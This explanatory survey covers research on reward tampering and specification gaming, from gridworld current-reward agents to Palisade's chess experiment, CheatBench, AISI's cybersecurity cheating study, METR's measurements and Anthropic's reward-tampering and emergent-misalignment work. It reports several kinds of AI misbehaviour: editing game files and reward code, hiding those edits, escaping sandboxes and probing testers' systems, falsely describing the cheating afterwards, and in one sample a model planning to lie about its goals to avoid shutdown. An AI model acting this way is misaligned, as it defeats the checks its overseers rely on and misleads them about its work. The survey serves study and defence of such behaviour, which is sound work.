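Everitt and colleagues also tested a current-reward agent in an earlier version of the world, which had more rocks than diamonds. The starting reward function correctly favoured diamonds, but the agent could push a word to make it favour rocks. The standard agent quickly learned to push the word and received more reward, but the current-reward agent was much better at collecting diamonds. It had learned two estimates of future success, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and at each step it used the one that matched the current reward function. If it had pushed the word by accident, it would have switched to rocks.

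### Three assumptions

The conclusion that current-reward agents have no reason to tamper depends on three assumptions. Everitt and colleagues represent each one by leaving arrows out of the diagram.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if other agents can read the function, because the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate, much as a person might sign a binding contract. The rewrite could score well under the agent's current reward function even though it changes what the agent will pursue later.

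The reward function must also be uninformative about what will happen next in the world. Suppose a user comes to fix any change in the parameters, and the direction they come from reveals where more diamonds are. A TI-considering agent that values diamonds might then flip a parameter to learn where they are. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need the reward function to be uninformative if it plans as though its later self will not look at the parameters.

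Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that the reward at each step depends on the state of the world and not on the current reward parameters. If the current function also gave a point for every parameter set to +1, even an agent that judged the future entirely by this function would have a reason to step on the squares, because the function would reward the change.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings will not fully satisfy these assumptions. They think stating the assumptions still helps, because designers can check which ones hold in a particular system and what follows if one doesn't. Like the 2016 theorem, the argument does not cover an agent that falsifies the information its reward function receives.

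### Learning the intended reward instead

A TI-considering agent resists correction, and a TI-ignoring agent is corrected only if it happens to meet the user. Everitt and colleagues describe two other designs in which the agent expects its reward function to change and plans for that change. Both are forms of what they call uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent's actions can't change what it should expect to learn about its goal.

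In direct learning, the agent treats the intended parameters Θ* as an unknown fact about the user. It starts by assigning a probability to each possible value of Θ* and updates these probabilities on evidence from the user. It tries to maximise the intended reward, so changing the implemented parameters does not help it.

Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that the user wants only diamonds or only rocks in the goal area, and knows that the user's corrections are accurate. Before it visits the user, every object is as likely to be worth −1 as +1, so whatever it puts there has an expected value of 0. After the visit, it can earn 1 per step if the user wants diamonds, or 2 per step with both rocks if the user wants rocks. Visiting the user therefore has an expected value of 1.5 per step. The agent learns nothing about what the user wants by stepping on a parameter square, so the expected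 value of doing that is still 0. The agent goes to the user as soon as possible, wherever the user is standing.

Direct learning requires the designer to specify how the user's behaviour depends on what the user wants. The agent cannot learn this from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. If the designer wrongly describes the user's corrections as random, the agent will ignore them. One proposal is to assume that users pursue their goals more or less rationally, but this assumption does not describe feedback that the agent has tampered with.

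The other design uses a counterfactual reward function. The designer chooses a fixed safe policy, and the agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed that policy. The agent then pursues that reward, whatever its implemented parameters are. On this board, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. If the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that under this policy the parameters would have come to favour diamonds. Flipping a parameter now does not affect that prediction.

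A counterfactual agent doesn't need a designer's description of how the user's behaviour reflects the intended reward, but it does need to learn how the reward function gets updated, and the update process must work the same way in the imagined case as in the real one. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction that the user makes to its reward function after it breaks something valuable, because under the safe policy nothing would have broken and the user would have had no reason to intervene.

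Both designs can require a lot of computation, and both give the agent a reason to seek more information about its goal. Seeking information is often desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. They suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with the TI-ignoring design, so that the agent plans for corrections but has no reason to stop people from changing how it learns. If the learning process caused problems, the user could switch that process off, and the agent would then pursue whatever reward function was implemented at the time.

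### Where the idea came from

Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing a program he called a Gödel machine. The program can rewrite any part of its own code, including its goal, but only after proving that the change is beneficial according to its current goal.

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that agents would want to preserve their reward functions so that their later actions would keep serving their present goals. Everitt and colleagues' 2016 results relied on a single assumption, which the later paper split into the three above. The later paper also shows that Omohundro's argument applies only to agents that consider how a new reward function would change their behaviour. The argument does not apply to the TI-ignoring design, which comes from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can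 safely interrupt. Those agents plan as though nobody will interrupt them.

### A version that learns its own reward

These designs assume that the agent can consult its reward function, or that its designers can describe the user accurately. But most reinforcement learning agents see only the reward they receive after each action. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built a current-reward agent that learns a model of its reward function from experience. Their method uses a forecast to decide whether the agent should learn from a new experience, whereas the Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes its code.

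An experience here is a record of a situation, the action the agent took, the reward it received, and the situation that followed. The agent stores its experiences and learns from random samples of them. It also keeps a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function, which estimates the total reward to come. When the actual reward for an action differs noticeably from the prediction, the agent checks the experience before storing it:

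1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
2. It runs both copies through simulated episodes from the same starting situations.
3. It scores both using its present reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

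The score for a simulated episode of n steps is the sum of the predicted rewards, discounted by γ per step, plus γⁿ times the value function's estimate of the return after step n.

In the method's version of rocks and diamonds, each diamond in the goal area earns 1 point per step and each rock loses 1. The agent can also press a switch that makes each rock earn 10, though rocks still lower its true performance score. The agent first trains for 15,000 steps in a safe version of the world without the switch, where its reward model can learn that rocks lose points. When the agent later finds the switch and gets 10 points for a rock, the reward differs from the model's prediction, which triggers a check. The copy of the agent that learns from this experience starts to pursue rocks, and the current reward model gives that copy a lower score. Each check in this world requires two training runs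 of 7,500 steps and 1,200 simulated moves.

Opryshko and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the agent's score for each copy is within ε of the true expected reward, the comparison between the two can be off by at most 2ε. The check therefore rejects every experience that would lower the true reward by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With a perfect simulation, ε is at most

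ε_R · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + ε_Q · γⁿ

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. In most of the gridworld experiments γ was 0.95 and n was 30. If ε_R were 0.01 and ε_Q were 0.2, ε would be about 0.2, and the check would be certain to catch only losses above 0.4. The highest possible total would be 20 if no step could pay more than 1 point. However, the errors in the formula are the largest anywhere, including in situations where the agent could cheat. The agent's initial training leaves those situations out, so its errors there could be much larger.

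Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. In one of the robot tasks, an arm had to reach for targets but could also earn a bonus of 50 by staying in a small area for 15 steps. Across ten runs per task, the ordinary learning algorithms exploited the false rewards. Agents using the method never saw the true reward but performed about as well as agents trained directly on it. In one gridworld, where a bucket made everything look like watered tomatoes, this worked only because the researchers gave the method a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes.

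A simpler method did nearly as well. It froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from every experience, using the frozen model's predictions in place of the rewards the agent received. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. In those tasks, most of the protection apparently came from learning the reward before the agent had a chance to cheat. The full check made a clear difference in a gridworld called Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present. There the frozen model contained errors and the agent took the shortcut, while agents using the full check kept avoiding it.

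The researchers also compared the method with a common approach that penalises an agent for straying too far from a trusted policy. They looked for a penalty strong enough to make the false reward unattractive but weak enough to let the agent improve on the trusted policy. In rocks and diamonds, they found no such penalty in any of ten runs.

The forecast has to look more than one training step ahead. Comparing the agent before and after a single step was unreliable because its behaviour changed only once its value function had begun to favour the new reward, and by then the agent was judging the change by values that had already shifted. The full method lets a copy of the agent change while the values used to judge it stay fixed. In the rocks and diamonds environment, the agent could not get a rock out of the goal area once it was in. Comparing the two copies from that point always gave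 the same result, so the researchers started both from the beginning.

The method adds enough computation that training the simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. It also needs initial experience that is free of cheating, and with no initial training the agents did no better than the ordinary algorithm. If the agent has already learned to value the wrong thing, the check can preserve that mistake. Opryshko and colleagues note that the check would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling for targets if the reward model had learned to value hitting them. The TI-considering agent has the same weakness when it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

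### Games where changing the rules is the task

A Baba Is You player has to notice that an object on the board is a rule and work out what changing it would achieve, which is the same ability that makes the gridworld agent a problem. Cloos and colleagues tested three leading models of 2024 on Baba Is AI, their simplified version of the game. Each model saw a picture of the starting board and had to write a plan. On the hardest levels reported, the models averaged between 15% and 20%. In one of these levels, the character Baba starts in a closed room, and the rule that walls stop movement is in a corner where the player cannot break it. The model has to give up control of Baba, take control of a key on the other side of the wall, and use the key to create a new way to win. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page describes a broader set of game tests that includes 40 Baba Is AI tasks, each scored pass or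 fail.

More recent results come from Baba Is Bench, which uses levels from the original game, so its scores are not comparable with those from Baba Is AI. Migdał and Grabowski, in *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, extracted the levels and game logic and let models play by typing moves. One early level can be won by breaking the rule that walls stop movement and walking to a flag, or by making the wall the object that wins the level. A year earlier, in a different test of the game, Claude Sonnet 4 had finished only the first introductory level. Migdał (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro* that, by August 2026, five models solved all eight introductory levels on every attempt. Four of them, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, also solved 14 of the 15 levels in the next stage.

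Migdał and Grabowski compared the models with a video of someone playing the game on its release day. The player solved the second-stage levels about four times as fast as Claude Fable 5, and also solved the bonus level that none of the models could solve. The models had network access during the test and could have looked for a walkthrough, but none tried, apparently because they assumed they were offline. The results show that current models can plan several rule changes in a row when the task requires it, but not whether they would change a rule that the user expected them to leave alone.

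## Language models that edited the chess board to win

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, gave language models a chance to change the rules of a game without asking them to. Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish published the experiment in February 2025 as *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. They told each model to win at chess against Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human or any of the models tested.

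The models worked through a shell, a text interface for running commands on a computer. The prompt began "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine". It named the program for submitting moves and included instructions to look around, start a game and play Black. The models also had more general instructions, which included trying straightforward approaches first. TIME reported that the models could also write notes before each move, which let the researchers follow the models' reasoning.

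Between 10 January and 13 February, the researchers ran what TIME described as hundreds of games with each of seven models. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game 37% of the time and succeeded in 6% of its games. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) made no attempt unless the researchers gave them a hint.

Several kinds of behaviour counted as hacking, whether or not the attempt worked. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) describes some models that altered the game's files and others that used Stockfish itself to choose their moves. Some models tried to replace their opponent.

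The hacking rates varied over time. In a preliminary test, o1-preview hacked all five of its games, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*. The researchers left the higher early rates out of the final study because the rates later dropped, possibly after OpenAI tightened the model's safeguards. Ladish told TIME that the published figures were approximate because developers change their models without telling users.

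A revised version of the paper added OpenAI's o3, which hacked more often than o1-preview. o3 still hacked when the researchers left out the invitation to look around, or the word "powerful", which they had suspected of encouraging the hacks.

### What the edit changed

While losing one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then gave itself a dominant position by editing the text file that recorded where each piece stood, and Stockfish resigned.

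Winning at chess means reaching a won position by legal moves from the standard starting position. The game program read the current position from a file, so a win in the program was a win at chess only if legal moves alone had changed the file. But the model could also edit the file directly. After it did, "win" meant beating Stockfish from a position the model had made up.

The rules of chess fix the opening position and allow only legal moves to change it. By editing the position, the model overrode those rules for the rest of the game, even though it left Stockfish's code alone. The position can also be seen as part of the game's state, so the edit blurs the line between state and rules. Everitt and colleagues' gridworld blurs the same line, because the parameters of its reward function are squares on the grid.

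The edit was also harder to detect afterwards than the exploits in simulated physics. The file used a standard notation that describes a position but not the moves that led to it. Someone who saw only the final file would need the list of moves or a log of the model's commands to tell whether Black had reached the position through good play or by editing the file.

Using Stockfish to choose moves doesn't change a rule in this way. Every move is legal and the file is accurate, but the result no longer shows how well the model plays. The 37% counts attempted hacks of all kinds, so the rate of attempts to change the board may have been lower.

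### "Win" or "play chess"

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to the word "cheating". López quotes him in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* as saying that it is "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and call it cheating when it solves the task with the moves available to it, which for Bergstrom included rewriting the board. López adds that the result would point to an alignment problem if the researchers had told the models to follow the rules and they had still broken them.

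Other critics pointed out that the prompt asked the models to win, not to play fairly. It also invited them to look around, and nothing protected the files. Editing a chess position is often legitimate. A programmer might do it to check that Stockfish resigns when it should, and a player might do it to practise finishing off won games. No tournament or rating depended on the result, and a model with no realistic chance of beating Stockfish could reasonably take the task for a puzzle with an unconventional answer.

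Ladish accepted that the experiment was somewhat ambiguous but thought the behaviour was closer to cheating. Almost all chess games follow well-known rules, the models know those rules, and most of the models given the same prompt didn't edit anything. He presented the experiment as proof that some reasoning models can behave this way, and said that he and his colleagues did not consider current models dangerous in the ways that worried them most.

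The comparison between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to hack once the researchers told them that normal play would not work. They may not have thought of it earlier. o1-preview's note is also ambiguous. It shows that the model could distinguish a fair win from an unfair one, but not that it understood that the researchers wanted a fair game, since the note is correct as a literal reading of the prompt.

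### Testing for misunderstanding

When Anthropic investigates harmful behaviour by its models, it asks a similar question, whether the model made an ordinary mistake or knowingly acted against the operator's wishes. Its researchers read the model's written reasoning, which they treat cautiously, and vary the set-up to see how the behaviour changes. Three versions of the prompt would help answer this question for the chess experiment.

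| Prompt | A model that misunderstood | A model that disregards a known rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Win" | edits the file | edits the file |
| "Change the position only by submitting legal moves. Losing is acceptable." | stops | continues |
| "Win. You may edit the files." | edits the file | edits the file |

The second prompt separates the two explanations. The third is a control that tests whether a model that stops under the second prompt can still find and edit the file.

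The words "losing is acceptable" matter because a model might otherwise see no way to obey both the rule and the instruction to win. The same conflict arises in the coding tasks of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), where the agent must follow a specification, pass every test and leave the test file alone, but one test contradicts the specification. The researchers later added a version that told the agent it could report the conflict instead. Without that option, an edit to a test is hard to judge. According to *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, correcting a test so that it accepts every right answer to an ambiguous problem could be reasonable or even desirable.

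A small experiment supports the critics' point about wording. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a chess test by Dean Valentine in which GPT-6 Astra was told that the researchers were measuring its ability to beat the best chess algorithms. The model could access a chess engine and used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, but never mentioned the engine in its final answer. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. In five games with this definition, the model never used the engine, and it lost.

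Five games are too few to show that the behaviour had disappeared. A model that still used the engine 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of not using it in any of five games. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so much of the behaviour probably depended on what "your ability" meant.

A model might also stop cheating because an explicit rule suggests that someone is checking. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that give agents opportunities to cheat, avoids detailed prohibitions partly for this reason. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the effect by adding a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate on one task fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line did not say what was allowed,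 so a clearer task can't explain the drop.

The best evidence that a model is disregarding a rule is that it has stated the rule itself. Phan and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that its manager could assess its abilities. After seven failed checks, the model found a colleague's submitted designs. It wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at them, but it opened the file in its next action. Repetition is weaker evidence, but it makes an accident less likely. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that models that hacked a game once almost always hacked again.

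### How often newer models cheat

The models and cheating rates in Palisade's first study are now out of date. In September 2026, Phan and colleagues reported results for nine newer agents. In their chess and Go tests, the agent plays another language model from a favourable position, so it can win without cheating. Asking a game engine for help counts as cheating.

| Agent | Cheating in chess and Go | Average over ten categories |
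|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

An agent's behaviour in board games is a poor guide to its behaviour in the other categories. DeepSeek V4 Pro never called the engine, but it cheated in every run of five other categories. The chess and Go figures also don't show how often these agents would edit a position file, because those tests offer an engine as the way to cheat.

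Phan and colleagues found that wording affected cheating here too. When they tried Valentine's test, replacing the request to beat the best chess algorithms with one to demonstrate chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. Telling the agent "Don't cheat!" or reminding it to submit its own work often reduced cheating but did not reliably stop it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with the own-work reminder.

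The harness can affect how often a model cheats as much as the prompt does. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in about 42% of runs with its developer's harness and about 97% with a general-purpose one. Older models cheated less on comparable tasks, partly because they found fewer opportunities to cheat. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also took fewer of the ones they found.

Developers report progress on some forms of this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task acts beyond the target it has permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Most of the cheating in CheatBench consists of reading or using forbidden help within the test environment, so Astra's average of 47% there doesn't contradict this result.

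Fable 5.2, released in November, cheated about 10% of the time on average in peralice's benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Peralice also found that in some apparently honest runs, Fable 5.2 made false statements about the code it had written.

### Five models in cybersecurity tests

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cybersecurity tests with stated rules. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system, but it may hack only within a set scope. AISI defines cheating as trying to reach the goal by a shortcut that falls outside this scope or that the rules forbid. The label does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

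A separate language model read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had identified. The monitor could still miss cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from 475 runs per model.

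| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The order of the three GPT models could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating rate, and thinks training methods matter a great deal.

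The GPT models mostly attacked systems outside the target or searched the internet for solutions, while the Claude models more often got around sandbox restrictions. These actions mainly crossed boundaries, whereas o1-preview's edit took place inside the game. In the most extreme case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage but said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

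When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they didn't reliably admit to it. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often said it had been allowed. AISI acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood, so stating the rules did not completely remove the ambiguity that critics found in the chess prompt.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably show when they were cheating. Opus 4.7, which decides when to write out its reasoning, wrote none for 87% of its cheating actions. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI has people review the transcripts before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

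### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the estimate comes from a logistic curve fitted to the model's results. The curve can be written as

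chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, H is the horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

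Suppose, as an invented example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a human 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If b is 1, the formula gives H = 16 × (successes/failures), so the result depends heavily on how the five cheating runs are counted.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
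|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 6.9 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 24 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 64 hours | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scored this way, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This method may underestimate the model, which might have solved some tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get around the test along with the ability to do the work, and it produced an estimate far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

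Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. It could also bias the estimate upwards if the model tends to cheat on tasks it cannot solve.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

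METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It warned that a future model that showed much less of this behaviour might have learned to avoid detection. METR said an ordinary test before release cannot rule this out, because checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

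## Language models that rewrote their own reward code

*Sycophancy to subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether a language model that had learned minor forms of cheating would go on to edit the code that calculates its own reward. The models in the study are now several generations old, but later researchers have reused its tasks and still disagree about how to interpret the models' behaviour.

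### From flattery to reward tampering

Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks, each rewarding a more serious kind of cheating than the last. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues rebuilt the series and describe its tasks in detail in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024).

| Task | What the user asks for | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Political sycophancy | An answer to a multiple-choice question, after describing their own views | Agreeing with the user |
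| Flattery | A rating of some weak poems for a university application | A favourable rating |
| Checklist (two versions) | Confirmation that a checklist was complete before an expensive experiment began | Making it look complete when it isn't |
| Reward code | The number of training episodes completed so far | Raising the output of the reward function |

In all but the first task, the model could run commands on a computer. Its instructions told it that it was in training and where to find the training code. They also gave it a scratchpad and said that neither the user nor the training process could see what it wrote there.

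The last task has no honest solution, because no file contains the number of episodes. The folder the model searches contains the reward function and a test that checks whether anyone has altered it. The model can raise its reward by editing the function and hide the edit by changing the test.

Anthropic never trained the model on this last task. In 32,768 trials, the model altered its reward function 45 times, or about once in 730, and in seven of those cases it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never attempted this in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

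The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. Training the model not to flatter users substantially reduced tampering, but the model still tampered significantly more often than a model trained only to be helpful. Adding a common form of safety training, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers, made no significant difference.

One in 730 is a low rate given how much the set-up helped the model to tamper. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model about its training, and given it a private place to plan. The reward code was also a mock version, so editing it didn't affect real training. Anthropic did not claim that the models in everyday use at the time would tamper in realistic situations.

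The helpful-only model and the model that had practised cheating could reach the same files, but only the second edited them. It had learned something that carried over to a file it had never seen in training. The step to editing that file was fairly small, though, because the model had already learned to falsify a checklist.

McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated the training on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and found no reward tampering. They collected the model's successful attempts at each task and fine-tuned it on them. In two of three runs, the model had too few successes on the first checklist task for training to continue. They then collected attempts by letting the model see its score, reflect on how to improve it, and try again. After this training, the model tampered with its reward function in two of three runs, though very rarely.

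Reflection also led models to falsify the checklist without any fine-tuning. On the harder version, GPT-4o-mini never did so in 10,000 single attempts, but with reflection it did so in 2% of runs, and one of the stronger models did so in 97%. Models therefore seem able to discover checklist falsification by exploring, at least when they can see their score and the score rewards only cheating. Denison and colleagues had suggested that such behaviour might be too complex to discover this way. Reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the reward code.

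The models' motives varied. In one case of tampering, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the edit would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". In many other runs its reasoning was less coherent. For example, it sometimes tried to finish the missing checklist items even though the instructions said it was too late.

Models may exploit such flaws more readily when they train in the environment that contains them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, one of which allows reward tampering. Models trained on these games by reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

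### Cheating on tests and wider misbehaviour

Denison and colleagues wrote tasks in which cheating was the way to earn a high reward. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examines what happens when a model learns to cheat on ordinary programming tasks. These tasks came from Anthropic's own model training and rewarded programs that passed tests.

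The researchers first told the model about some weaknesses in the tests, either in documents added to its training data or in its instructions. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to make the tests report a pass for programs that did not solve the problem.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that as the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the researchers had not trained. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors, and pretended to share its developers' aims. In one sample, when a user asked about its goals, the model reasoned that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, that admitting this would lead to its shutdown, and that it should say it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a deliberately weak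 tool for detecting misalignment.

Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. In an earlier example, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character a model plays as well as its skills. Its training text probably contains many people who cheat, lie and do other harm. Rewarding the model for cheating that it recognizes as wrong may strengthen a character who does all of these things. If the model has permission to take the same shortcut, an honest and cooperative assistant could take it too, so the reward is less likely to make the model dishonest elsewhere.

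Anthropic tested this explanation by changing the model's instructions during training. Strict warnings against reward hacking led to much more misalignment, while instructions that allowed or encouraged it, a method called inoculation prompting, greatly reduced misalignment. Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the model from cheating on the tests, but it limits what the model learns from cheating. Anthropic says it uses the method in training Claude, as a backup safeguard in case hacks go undetected.

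The other remedies had drawbacks. Preventing the hacks would remove the cause, for instance by using graders that the model cannot edit, but blocking every hack is hard. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's judgements of its answers, made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned in programming tasks.

Giving a model permission also has limits. In earlier work on this method, Anthropic found it hard to predict which wording would work best, and the effect sometimes weakened with longer training.

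### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for misbehaviour that remains after such remedies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. For every mixture with up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned.

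The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer as a string in the programming language Python. The questions were still not about code, but the format resembled the training data. The rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and to 25% for one trained on 90%. In a similar experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

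Later training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation did not fully solve the problem. Models first trained on insecure code could still misbehave when a prompt resembled that code. This fits Anthropic's finding that human feedback had improved its model more in conversation than in programming.

In small fine-tuning experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting also left misalignment that depended on the wording of the prompt. The sentence that had given permission during training could set off misbehaviour later, and so could similar sentences, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller when the model learned from its own outputs or when the training examples included reasoning. Anthropic's training probably has both features, so these results may overstate the problem there. The experiments also did not use reinforcement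 learning on real coding tasks. The remedies often reduced misbehaviour even when a trigger was present, so they may still be worth using.

Attempts in 2026 to reproduce the November study's main result with openly available models have had mixed success. The models learned to cheat on coding tests, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent in one set of experiments and almost absent in another. In the first set, permission to cheat brought no clear benefit. In the second, telling the model during training that cheating was unacceptable did not produce the wider misalignment, although Anthropic had found that such warnings made it worse. The experiments used different models and tasks from Anthropic's, and in some the models discovered the hacks without reading about them first. Nobody has established which of these differences matters.

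OpenAI reported another negative result in March 2026. It ran two of the November study's tests on a version of its o3 model from a capabilities-focused stage of training and found no misaligned behaviour. But successful reward hacking was very rare throughout that stage, so the result is weak evidence about models that cheat often.

What a model learns before reinforcement learning also seems to affect reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking learned at an earlier stage can become severe during reinforcement learning, even in weak models, and can spread to new kinds of task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on one set of exploits and testing them on others. Qwen models used the other exploits more often only when asked to hack, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

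### Seeking reward or repeating a habit

A model that edits tests may have learned only that editing tests earns reward, or it may work out whatever its grader rewards and try to provide it. Both kinds of model would edit the same file in training, but they would behave differently once the reward depended on something else.

| Situation | A habit of editing tests | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
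| The model comes to believe that the grader rewards honesty | It keeps editing tests | It stops |
| A grader rewards disobeying the user, and there are no tests to edit | It has no reason to disobey | It disobeys |
| The model can raise its reward directly, even though the tests fail | It may ignore the chance | It takes it |

The last row comes from Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which describes a model that finds a bug that lets it overwrite the reward used in training. If the model's goal is to maximize that reward, it will use the bug even when its tests fail and the logged score is low. A current-reward agent like the one in Everitt and colleagues' gridworld would not use the bug, because it judges the future by its current reward rather than the altered one.

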